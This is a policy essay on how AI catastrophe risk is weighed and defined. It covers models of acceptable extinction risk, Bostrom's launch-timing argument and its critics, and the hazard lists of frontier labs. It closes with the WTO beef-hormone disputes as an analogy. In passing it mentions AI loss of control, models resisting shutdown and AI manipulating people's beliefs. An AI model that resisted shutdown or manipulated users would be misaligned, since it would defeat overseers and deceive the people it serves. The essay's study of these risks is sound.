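The right value of γ is partly a question of fact, since economists can observe how people trade money against risk, but nobody has observed how people feel about a 55-fold increase in everyone's consumption. The answer also differs between people, and Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people. With γ at 2, his formula implies that someone who consumes as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7% for this growth, while someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%. A government that uses a single γ in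 the formula is therefore choosing whose attitude to apply to everyone.

### Cures justify more risk than riches

In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it switches the AI on, and the AI may also lengthen life. Jones supposes that it halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting:

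| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or more, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does. The model sets no such limit on the benefit of longer lives. Longer lives are also measured in the same units as extinction, because both change life expectancy.

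This suggests that, in a benefit test, most of the case for accepting a serious risk has to rest on medical benefits. A claim that a model will make people much richer should count for fairly little against a chance of extinction, while a claim that it will double their lifespan could count for a great deal. But doubling lifespan would require halving the death rate, which is far more than a few new drugs would achieve.

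Jones also found that caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If the AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, discounting the future less reduces the acceptable risk at a γ of 2 from 7% to 3%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

The model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the AI is less dangerous. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones points out that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify more caution.

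### Counting the people who die while others wait

Nick Bostrom's earlier case for putting the prevention of extinction first rested on the vast number of possible future people. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines when to launch AI that far surpasses human abilities if only people now alive count. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths.

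The simplest version assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch instead kills everybody with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that cut-off depends heavily on the assumptions. If medicine added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. If people cared 3% less about each successive year, it would be about 44% even with the full 1,400 years.

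Safety research can make it worthwhile to delay launching superintelligence. In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero when the risk starts at 5%, eight months at 20%, and more than nine years at 50%. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years. But he warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

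The best delay also differs from person to person. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 20% to 7%. A 20-year-old has about a 1% chance of dying during the wait, so waiting raises their chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 92%. For an 80-year-old with a 50% chance of dying in that time, waiting lowers the chance of seeing a successful launch from 80% to about 47%. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor would generally be better off with an earlier launch, and that a government that prioritized the worst off would therefore wait less.

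### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this calculation ignores future generations, although many people now alive care about them. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a serious chance of everyone's death in exchange for a lifespan of a thousand years. His third objection is that the calculation leaves out consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches such a system.

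Häggström cites no survey for his view of what ordinary people want, but the objection doesn't depend on one. Surgeons are not allowed to operate on a patient who refuses, even if the patient is mistaken about life expectancy. Bostrom's surgery comparison works for one patient who decides for himself, but launching the AI would be like operating on 8 billion people, many of whom had refused.

Another difficulty arises from a footnote in which Bostrom remarks that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would call this an improvement. One could reasonably reply that killing people on purpose is worse than taking a risk, but that would mean life expectancy is not the only thing that matters.

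In practice, the weakest assumption may be that the medical benefits depend on launching the most dangerous system. Bostrom accepts that if anti-ageing treatments arrived by another route, people could reasonably wait much longer before launching it. Drafters therefore need to ask which benefits a given rule would sacrifice. A limit on superintelligence might delay a cure for ageing, but a rule that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a virus more contagious probably sacrifices much less.

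### A drug-discovery model under cost-benefit analysis

Whether to add up benefits and risks at all is a further choice. Suppose a company has a model that speeds up drug discovery, and would also slightly raise the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 20 million people. It could open the model to everyone, restrict it to laboratories whose identity it has checked, or not release it. All the figures are invented:

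| Option | Lives the drugs save each year | Added yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected pandemic deaths each year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Checked laboratories only | 9,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 8,800 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cost-benefit analysis favors the option with the largest net benefit, which is to restrict the model to laboratories. Opening it to everyone would save 1,000 more patients but add 1,800 expected deaths from the pandemic. The FRONTIER Act's definition is looser. The benefits outweigh the risk under both options, so an auditor applying the definition could approve the open release.

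Cost-benefit analysis counts the patients who would die for lack of a drug, whom people easily overlook because nobody knows their names. But it requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and AI evaluators could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the open model's true chance of causing the pandemic is 1 in 1,000, it causes 20,000 expected deaths and its surplus becomes a loss. The method also does not account for who gains and who loses, and in its simplest form it gives no extra weight to very large disasters.

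### Giving the worst outcome priority

A precautionary rule doesn't require a probability estimate. Its strictest form, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Both kinds of release could lead to 20 million deaths, while withholding the model leads to 10,000 deaths a year, so maximin would rule out any release, even if the chance of the pandemic were one in a trillion.

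Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of precaution are paralysing, because precautions create risks of their own. For example, a regulator who demands more testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but others die waiting for good ones. In the invented case, a natural pandemic could also kill 20 million people, and the model might have found a vaccine in time. Withholding the model would then have the same worst outcome as releasing it, so the rule would not favour either choice.

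Defenders of precaution can limit when it applies. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowed conditions from Rawls, including that decision-makers have no reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. These conditions might fit a model whose main benefit is slightly better advertising, but they don't fit this one well, because 10,000 lives a year are not a minor gain. Sunstein also accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes. Under it, governments take special measures against the worst cases even without good estimates of their probability, but still consider the measures' drawbacks. He could therefore support restricting the model to laboratories, which gives up a tenth of the medical benefit and removes most of the danger.

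### Limits on risk without consent

Someone who thinks in terms of rights would ask whether an AI company may expose people to a risk of catastrophe at all. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas an AI company asks almost none of the people it may endanger.

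An absolute right not to face risk from others would be unworkable. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people endanger others whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu. Häggström agrees that giving every person a veto would in effect ban any project that affects many people. He asks instead for democratic consent, from voters who understand the risk and have had a chance to make it an election issue. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, similarly called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and there is "strong public buy-in" (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

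Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more flexible rule in his work on the ethics of risk. He holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people endangered by cars also benefit from them.

In the invented case, opening the model to everyone adds about 1 in 4 million to the average person's yearly chance of death. This is below the 1 in a million that Britain's safety regulator regards as broadly acceptable, so a limit on each person's risk would allow it, though a limit on the size of the disaster might not. Under Hansson's rule, whether the risk is acceptable depends largely on who gets the drugs. If they are cheap everywhere, the average person is five times as likely to be saved by them as killed by the pandemic.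 If only rich countries can afford them, people elsewhere bear the risk for almost no benefit and could fairly object, even though the total number of lives saved is the same.

Limiting the risk from each AI model also does little to limit the combined risk from many. Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a Faust parameter, the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI in return for its benefits. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If companies took a 2% risk of extinction with each new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

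Most versions of the three rules, though not strict maximin, could allow the compromise of restricting the model to laboratories. But sometimes no such compromise is available. If the company could only publish the model's weights for anyone to download or keep them private, and the figures for open release still held, cost-benefit analysis would favour publishing and maximin would forbid it. A defender of rights would ask who would get the drugs and whether the people at risk had any say. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would settle that disagreement for everybody by writing a form of cost-benefit analysis into a definition.

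## Who decides which AI capabilities are hazardous?

Someone has to decide which of a model's abilities to treat as dangerous before anyone can weigh its benefits against its catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep one list of the hazards they consider worst and another to comply with laws and codes. OpenAI's own list is in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its compliance list is in the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). Anthropic's own list is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and it describes its compliance list on a page about its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's list is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

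In the table, "compliance only" means a company includes the hazard only in its compliance list. "Research" means OpenAI studies the hazard and includes it in its compliance list but does not yet track it under its own framework. The last column combines California's law with the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code | US definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
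| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Compliance only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Compliance only | Yes | Yes | Yes, but in California only without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Research | Yes | Yes, at a lower tier | Yes | Yes |
| AI research by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | No |
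| Manipulation | Compliance only | Compliance only | Yes, but exploratory | Yes | No |

Everyone lists biological and chemical weapons, but they agree less about other capabilities. Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks because it covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Yet Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, asks Congress for a law letting the US government block models over four risks, including cyberattacks. Anthropic has a third list, for regulators, which is longer than the one it applies to itself.

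Unlike the other capabilities in the table, automating AI research harms nobody directly. The companies list it because it could speed up every other danger. The American definitions are based on events that kill people or destroy property, so they leave it out.

### Three decisions about persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a possible severe risk until April 2025. It then adopted five criteria, under which a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its risk framework and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement which criterion persuasion fails, but the last is clearly hard to meet, because a campaign that shifts opinion over several months is not instantaneous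 and people can change their minds back.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company was concerned about models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google also expects this harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against it. But it treats these points as reasons to avoid the costliest security measures, whereas under OpenAI's criteria, slowness is a reason not to track a hazard at all. The two companies could therefore agree about how manipulation works and still disagree about whether to track it.

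The EU's code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation regardless of their own criteria. The European Commission gives a political reason for this, saying such abilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights". Under the code, how fast a harm can happen is only one of six characteristics that can strengthen the case for including it. Another is whether the risk grows as more people use the model.

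OpenAI brought persuasion back into its documents in May 2026, in the list of hazards it wrote partly for the European code. It calls its approach exploratory. It defines three tiers of capability for every other hazard on the list but none for manipulation, and it would rather look for influence operations after release than test models for the ability beforehand. This is sensible up to a point, since a network of fake accounts is easier to spot in patterns of use than in tests before release. But a company can't monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

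Anthropic's compliance list changed in a similar way. When Anthropic announced the list in December 2025, with California's law in mind, the summary did not mention manipulation. By July 2026 Anthropic was including manipulation, probably because Europe requires it and California does not.

### How persuasive is AI?

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared conversational AI with skilled people who had strong incentives to win. AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Training the humans did not appear to close the gap, according to a passage quoted in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026). These results make it hard to argue that superhuman persuasion is implausible or impossible to measure.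 They don't establish that it is severe in OpenAI's sense, because winning a debate or a donation doesn't show that it could cause a catastrophe.

Even a small effect could matter in politics, though. One voter in a hundred switching sides would be enough to reverse an election decided by less than two points.

### Which influence is harmful?

Suppose one chatbot openly argues for a tax cut and moves its users' opinions by ten points, while another covertly slants its answers and moves them by two. A test that measured only the change in opinion would rate the open chatbot as five times as hazardous. Most people would probably think the covert one was worse, because its users didn't know they were being influenced. A drafter needs a view about which ways of influencing people are legitimate before calling either chatbot harmful.

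A drafter could judge influence by its results, but people sometimes disagree about which results are harmful. Few would object to a chatbot that persuades smokers to quit. If a devout young man loses his faith after a month of conversations with a chatbot, however, his minister may think he has been gravely harmed, while his atheist sister may think he has learned something. A rule-maker who sides with either of them is judging which religious beliefs people ought to hold, and many people already object when content norms seem to do that.

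Judging the method instead of the result avoids some of this. Hardly anyone defends lying to voters about the date of an election, or exploiting a person with dementia. But the European code groups persuasion and personalised targeting with deception as means of "strategic distortion", and good teachers and doctors also adapt what they say to each person. Calling something a distortion also implies an undistorted set of beliefs to compare it with. People's beliefs always come partly from parents, newspapers and advertisements, so a drafter would have to decide which of those influences belong in the comparison.

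Testing for manipulation raises the same problem. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study in which researchers measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to have no AI, talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or talk to a model without such explicit instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. Such a study can show that a conversation changed someone's mind, but not that the model manipulated them, because a sound argument can also change minds. Google DeepMind therefore also measures a model's propensity to manipulate, which requires someone to decide which tactics are manipulative.

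Google's definition refers to "identified" high-stakes contexts but leaves open who identifies them, so officials with opposing political values could both adopt it unchanged. A Chinese official might apply it to a chatbot that argues well for multi-party elections, since China's generative AI standard already treats inciting subversion as a safety risk, while an American official might apply it to one that argues well for Communist Party rule.

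A narrower definition might avoid most of this problem. Drafters could count persuasion as hazardous only when it serves another harm already on the list, such as talking an engineer into switching off a safeguard or recruiting people for a chemical attack. Then nobody would have to rule on political or religious opinions. But this definition would exclude most election interference, which is one of the main reasons people worry about manipulation.

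### The same skill in different hands

People mostly agree about what they want to prevent in biology and cybersecurity, but the relevant AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both good and bad purposes. Anthropic points out that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery could also make it cheaper to develop a dangerous virus. It also reports that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders and attackers both need to find such flaws, whether to repair them or to exploit them.

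Whoever drafts a standard has to choose how much help makes a model hazardous and what baseline to measure that help against. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons. For help with new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus is 5% with the tools of 2021, 8% with the best models of 2023, 18% with a model that anyone can download today, and 20% with a new model. The new model quadruples the chance compared with the 2021 tools, multiplies it by two and a half compared with the 2023 models, and raises it by only a ninth compared with the downloadable model. All three comparisons are correct, and a company could use the first to justify restricting the model or the last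 to justify releasing it.

Whether a capability counts as hazardous also depends on the size of the disaster and the attacker's resources. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. The attacker in its scenario is a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A new pathogen that could kill 100,000 people would fall well below this threshold, though its toll would be 2,000 times California's figure of 50.

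The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for publicly available help protects teachers and students, but much of a model's value to a novice comes from choosing among public facts. A model might pick out the forty published papers that each describe one step of a process, and explain why the last attempt failed. Every fact in its answer may be public, though no library has the whole answer. OpenAI places gathering public information within separate fields in its lowest tier. Its second tier covers help that resembles a conversation with an expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to find online. That distinction seems more useful than a simple exclusion, but it makes it harder for a student to know in advance which questions a chatbot will refuse.

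### Who gets an exception?

When an ability is useful to both defenders and attackers, a company can give it to some people and withhold it from others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is available to the public with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This resembles how pharmacies handle strong painkillers, except that Anthropic both makes the product and decides who qualifies for it.

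Anthropic's policy page (2026) gives two criteria from 2024 for relaxing safeguards: how trustworthy a partner is and how beneficial its project would be. Both require value judgments. A university in Boston with a compliance office will look trustworthy more easily than a vaccine laboratory in Lagos or a self-taught security researcher in Hanoi, even if all three are equally honest. An intelligence agency might be highly trusted by its own government and still prefer to keep a software flaw secret so it can spy on others.

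These decisions also affect people who never apply. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to the launch partners of a defensive programme, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their users got protection first, while a hospital that relies on obscure local software had to wait and had no say in what counted as critical. This may well have been the best way to protect the most people quickly, and giving everyone access at once would have helped attackers too.

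Insiders are a further exception, because employees may be able to use a model without the public safeguards. Google thinks its ordinary background checks and access restrictions are enough to guard against employees misusing the weapons, cyber and manipulation capabilities on its list. Anthropic recommends much stricter controls across the industry once AI can automate AI research, including limits that even a company's chief executive could not get around. It doesn't promise to follow this recommendation on its own.

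### What would someone else put on the list?

A dissident might put mass surveillance first on a list of hazardous AI capabilities. East Germany's secret police employed roughly 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, and AI could read and summarise everybody's messages with far fewer staff. A pacifist government might add weapons that choose their own targets, and a trade union might add the displacement of workers. None of these three concerns has its own entry in OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's framework. The European code's examples of further risks include risks to privacy and economic security, and concentration of power, but companies need not treat any of these as systemic.

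There are respectable reasons to leave surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses off lists of hazardous capabilities. Surveillance mostly depends on ordinary skills, such as reading and summarising, so a capability threshold for it would catch nearly every useful model. A law about what police may collect would be a better tool. For autonomous weapons, the important decision is often whether an army uses them, and rules for armies might work better than tests of general-purpose models. Job losses usually build up across a whole economy, and no company's tests can measure them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes these issues seriously but treats them separately from model testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks. He also proposes banning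 fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, and suggests wage insurance for disrupted workers.

These reasons don't fully explain the lists. Manipulation also depends on ordinary skills, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand, but manipulation is still on OpenAI's compliance list because Europe requires it. Surveillance could be on that list too if European drafters had chosen it.

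The choice of hazards may partly reflect who wrote the first lists. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Developers who ask how their product might cause a catastrophe will naturally think of theft, misuse and malfunction. Even in good faith, they are less likely to think of harms that happen when the product works as intended and the customer is satisfied, such as when an employer replaces a call centre or a ministry reads its citizens' mail.

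Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It lists this capability because AI progress might then become dangerously fast. A trade union could list the same capability, with the same test, because the researchers would lose their jobs, but it would ask for wage insurance and retraining instead of tighter computer security.

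## What happened when trade law asked science to settle disputes over food safety?

No court chooses between an AI company's list of hazards and a trade union's, but countries that disagree about hazards in food have something like one. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade rules for most of the world, has let exporting countries challenge other countries' food safety rules as unscientific. The disputes show how far governments with different values can settle a safety question by appealing to evidence.

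### What the food safety agreement requires

A government may ban a foreign food because it is dangerous or because local farmers want less competition. Officials who want to protect farmers will usually say that they are protecting consumers, so trade negotiators needed a way to tell the difference. Under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), each country chooses its own "appropriate level of protection", which is roughly its risk tolerance, but it has to support its rules with science. Four provisions matter most:

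- Article 3.3 lets a country be stricter than international standards, as long as it complies with the rest of the agreement.
- Article 5.1 requires countries to base their measures on a risk assessment.
- Article 5.5 tells countries to avoid arbitrary differences in how much protection they demand in different situations, if the differences lead to discrimination or disguise a restriction on trade.
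- Article 5.7 allows provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the country must look for more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

The international standards for food come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body of member governments that two UN agencies set up in the 1960s. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, WTO judges presume it is lawful.

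### Europe's ban on hormones in beef

Farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster on less feed. Europeans became alarmed about this around 1980, when inspectors in Italy found DES, a synthetic hormone that can cause cancer, in baby food made from veal. The European Community adopted its first restrictions in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014), and by the end of the decade it had banned six other hormones as growth promoters. The ban applied to both European and imported beef, so the United States and Canada, which allowed the hormones, lost most of their beef exports to Europe.

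In July 1995, six months after the food agreement took effect, Codex members considered limits on the residues that five of the hormones could leave in meat. Expert advisers had judged the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. The report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission records that members had just "overwhelmingly confirmed" that standards should rest on sound science, but they still could not agree on the limits. European countries wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year. Their motion to postpone the debate failed by 31 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions. At the request of the United States, members then voted by secret ballot and adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

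At the session where they narrowly approved a world standard for the beef hormones, members also considered limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. This time a motion to postpone passed by 33 votes to 31. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed delay for the beef hormones but supported it for the milk hormone, while Britain, Iraq and Kenya switched the other way. Seventeen years later, the limits for the milk hormone were still on hold, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012).

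Codex limits are not binding on member countries, as a British minister told Parliament that October (Hansard 1995). But under the new trade agreement, a country with stricter rules might have to defend them before WTO judges. The conference the Europeans had wanted to wait for did not change their policy either. In early 1996, The Independent reported that Europe's agriculture ministers had kept the ban and tightened its enforcement, although a panel of independent scientists had just found five hormones safe under prescribed conditions. Only Britain wanted to let farmers use them.

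### The 1998 ruling

The United States and Canada took Europe to the WTO in 1996, and a panel ruled in their favour the following year. Europe appealed. In January 1998 the Appellate Body, which reviews panels' legal reasoning, agreed that the ban was unlawful because Europe had not produced a risk assessment that reasonably supported it. But it rejected much of the panel's reasoning and left governments considerable freedom.

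The appeal judges rejected the panel's view of Codex standards as almost binding law, and called a country's right to choose its own level of protection "an important right". They held that a government may sometimes act on a minority opinion from qualified scientists, especially if the risk is to human life, and that a risk doesn't need to reach any minimum size. They also rejected the panel's sharp distinction between risk assessment and risk management, because the treaty never mentions risk management. The judges wanted assessors to look beyond the laboratory to "the real world where people live and work and die", so an assessment could consider whether farmers would misuse the hormones and whether inspectors would catch them.

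Europe lost because its evidence did not address the question in dispute. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but did not examine the small residues in meat from treated cattle. The studies that did examine residues mostly found the meat safe if farmers followed good practice. Europe made the relevant argument that farmers might not follow it, but had not assessed how much harm this would do.

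One of the panel's scientific advisers, George Lucier, gave Europe some support. He estimated that between zero and one in every million women would get breast cancer from the added oestrogen in treated beef. With roughly 190 million women in the European Union at the time, that meant at most about 190 cases over their lifetimes. Even if every case were fatal, the risk to each woman would be far below the one in a million *per year* that Britain's safety regulator calls broadly acceptable. The judges gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not based it on his own research into residues in meat, not because the risk was too small. A government with a suitable study could still have acted to prevent those 190 cases. The ruling was mainly about evidence and did not set a level of cancer risk that Europeans had to accept.

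Europe had a harder time meeting the requirement for evidence on MGA, one of the synthetic hormones. The United States and Canada declined to submit any assessment of it because the material they knew of was proprietary and confidential. The judges found "an almost complete absence of evidence", which counted against Europe because it needed a risk assessment to justify its ban. Article 5.7 allows provisional bans when scientific evidence is insufficient, but Europe had chosen not to rely on it.

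The judges also compared the hormone ban with Europe's treatment of carbadox, an additive in piglet feed. Carbadox can cause cancer by damaging genes, yet Europe allowed it. The panel inferred that Europe was using the hormone ban to protect its beef farmers, who had a surplus to sell. The appeal judges agreed that Europe had not justified the difference, but they did not think the ban was disguised protectionism. European farmers had to obey it too, and the records showed deep public anxiety about cancer and black-market drugs. Europe was already reviewing carbadox, and banned it as a feed additive that December.

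### Sanctions, new studies and a quota

Europe kept the hormone ban after its deadline to comply passed in May 1999. WTO arbitrators then estimated the annual damage to American exports at $116.8 million, according to the US trade representative's case history, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* lists the figure for Canada as C$11.3 million. Both countries imposed duties of 100% on European goods worth those amounts. The duties affected producers outside the beef trade, including makers of Roquefort cheese.

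Europe meanwhile commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it made the ban permanent for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisional for the other five until it had better evidence. It then argued that it had complied and that the sanctions should end. A new panel found the revised ban unlawful as well, but in October 2008 the appeal judges overturned that finding. They left open whether the ban was lawful because too few facts had been established to decide. The ban and the sanctions stayed in place, while Europe, the United States and Canada all declared victory (Böckenförde 2008, *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*).

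The judges also found that the panel had chosen two of its scientific advisers badly. Both had taken part in the expert evaluations behind the Codex limits. According to the USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, the advisers' institutional affiliations had compromised the panel's independence. Europe interpreted the finding to mean that when a country challenges a scientific assessment, the people who wrote it should not advise the judges (WTO, 2008).

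The WTO Appellate Body went further in 2008 than it had ten years earlier, holding that a risk assessment "cannot be entirely isolated" from the level of protection a country has chosen. Europe's aim was "no (avoidable) risk" from cancer-causing chemicals deliberately added to food. A country with that aim may need to investigate effects that a more tolerant country would ignore, but its aim must not determine the findings. Heather Douglas made a similar distinction in the debate over inductive risk.

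The parties settled in 2009 without agreeing about the science. Europe kept its ban but opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States reduced its sanctions and later suspended them. In 2019 Europe reserved 35,000 of the quota's 45,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years, according to the EEAS (2019), the EU's diplomatic service. Members of the European Parliament approved the deal by 457 votes to 140 (European Parliament, *EU/USA Agreement on the Allocation of a Share*, 2019).

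### Ractopamine and a majority of two

Codex members had a similar argument over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The European Union and China banned it, while the United States, Canada and Brazil wanted a world standard that allowed small residues. After members failed to agree in 2011, the US Trade Representative complained that "political considerations should not cloud" the decisions of a food safety authority.

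In July 2012 members voted 68 to 64 to decide the matter, then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, according to the WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. This time the European Union had asked for the secret ballot, though in 1995 the European Community's observer had protested that a secret ballot contradicted Codex's promises of transparency.

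The American delegation described the opposition as "primarily based on non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns". That was partly fair, since European ministers later condemned the vote by restating their general ban on growth promoters. But Europe's food safety agency had also raised a scientific objection in 2009, that the main human study behind the limits involved only six healthy men. Whether six volunteers are enough depends on how much doubt people will accept about a drug whose main benefit is leaner pork, and the study can't settle that.

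Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, connects these narrow votes with the WTO. Codex used to resemble a club of senior food safety officials who worked by consensus. It became more political once its standards carried legal weight in trade disputes, because members had more reason to fight over them, and majority voting became more common.

### Genetically modified crops

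Europe stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until Europe had new rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. Several governments also banned particular crops that Europe had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003.

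The panel's September 2006 report found that Europe had operated an unofficial moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in completing its approval procedures, as well as undue delay for 24 individual products. The panel also ruled against national bans in six countries because those governments had not based them on adequate risk assessments. They couldn't rely on Article 5.7 either, because Europe's own scientific committees had already found enough evidence to assess the crops.

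Europe lost mainly because it had neither approved the GM crops nor given a lawful reason for refusing them. It could have refused a crop promptly after a proper assessment without breaking the rule against undue delay. The panel expressly declined to decide whether GM products were safe, although newspapers often reported the result as a victory for GM food. The panel also did not decide whether GM products were "like" conventional ones, or question Europe's right to require approval before sale.

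In 2015 the European Union changed its law to let member countries ban the growing of approved GM crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy and social or economic effects. More than half of them used the power within months. Governments that had struggled to justify their bans with scientific evidence of danger could now say openly that they did not want this kind of farming.

### Protectionism, deliberation and framing

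Economists have good reasons to want some scientific review of safety rules. Alan Sykes argued in *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade* (1999) that protecting local producers through regulation usually wastes more than a tariff does. A tariff and a pointless safety test both make foreign goods more expensive, but only the tariff raises money for the government. Cass Sunstein suggested in *Laws of Fear* that European farmers had invoked precaution to limit competition from American farmers, who relied more on GM crops. Requiring a risk assessment makes it harder for a government to pass off a favour to farmers as a health measure.

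The hormone case doesn't illustrate this well, because the appeal judges struck down a ban they thought was sincere. Sykes himself was pessimistic in a later article, *Domestic Regulation, Sovereignty, and Scientific Evidence Requirements* (2002). He saw a conflict between demanding real scientific evidence and letting countries choose how much risk to take. If a country may insist on zero risk, even very weak evidence of danger can justify a ban, so the evidence requirement rules out almost no bans. If judges demand strong evidence, they override the country's decision to be cautious when the evidence is weak. The WTO's judges have tried to avoid this by requiring evidence about the specific risk while accepting whatever level of risk a country chooses to tolerate. This compromise is sensible, but it still puts very cautious countries at a disadvantage when nobody has done the relevant study.

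Robert Howse was more hopeful in *Democracy, Science, and Free Trade* (2000). He argued that the agreement's requirements could improve democratic decisions about risk instead of replacing them. In his view, voters may still choose caution, but they choose better when officials must examine the evidence and explain how it supports the rule. Europe's response to the 1998 ruling gives his argument some support. Europe paid for new research and ended up claiming less than before, banning one hormone permanently and five provisionally. But no European consumer gained access to hormone-treated beef as a result, and the research may have served mainly to defend a decision ministers had already made.

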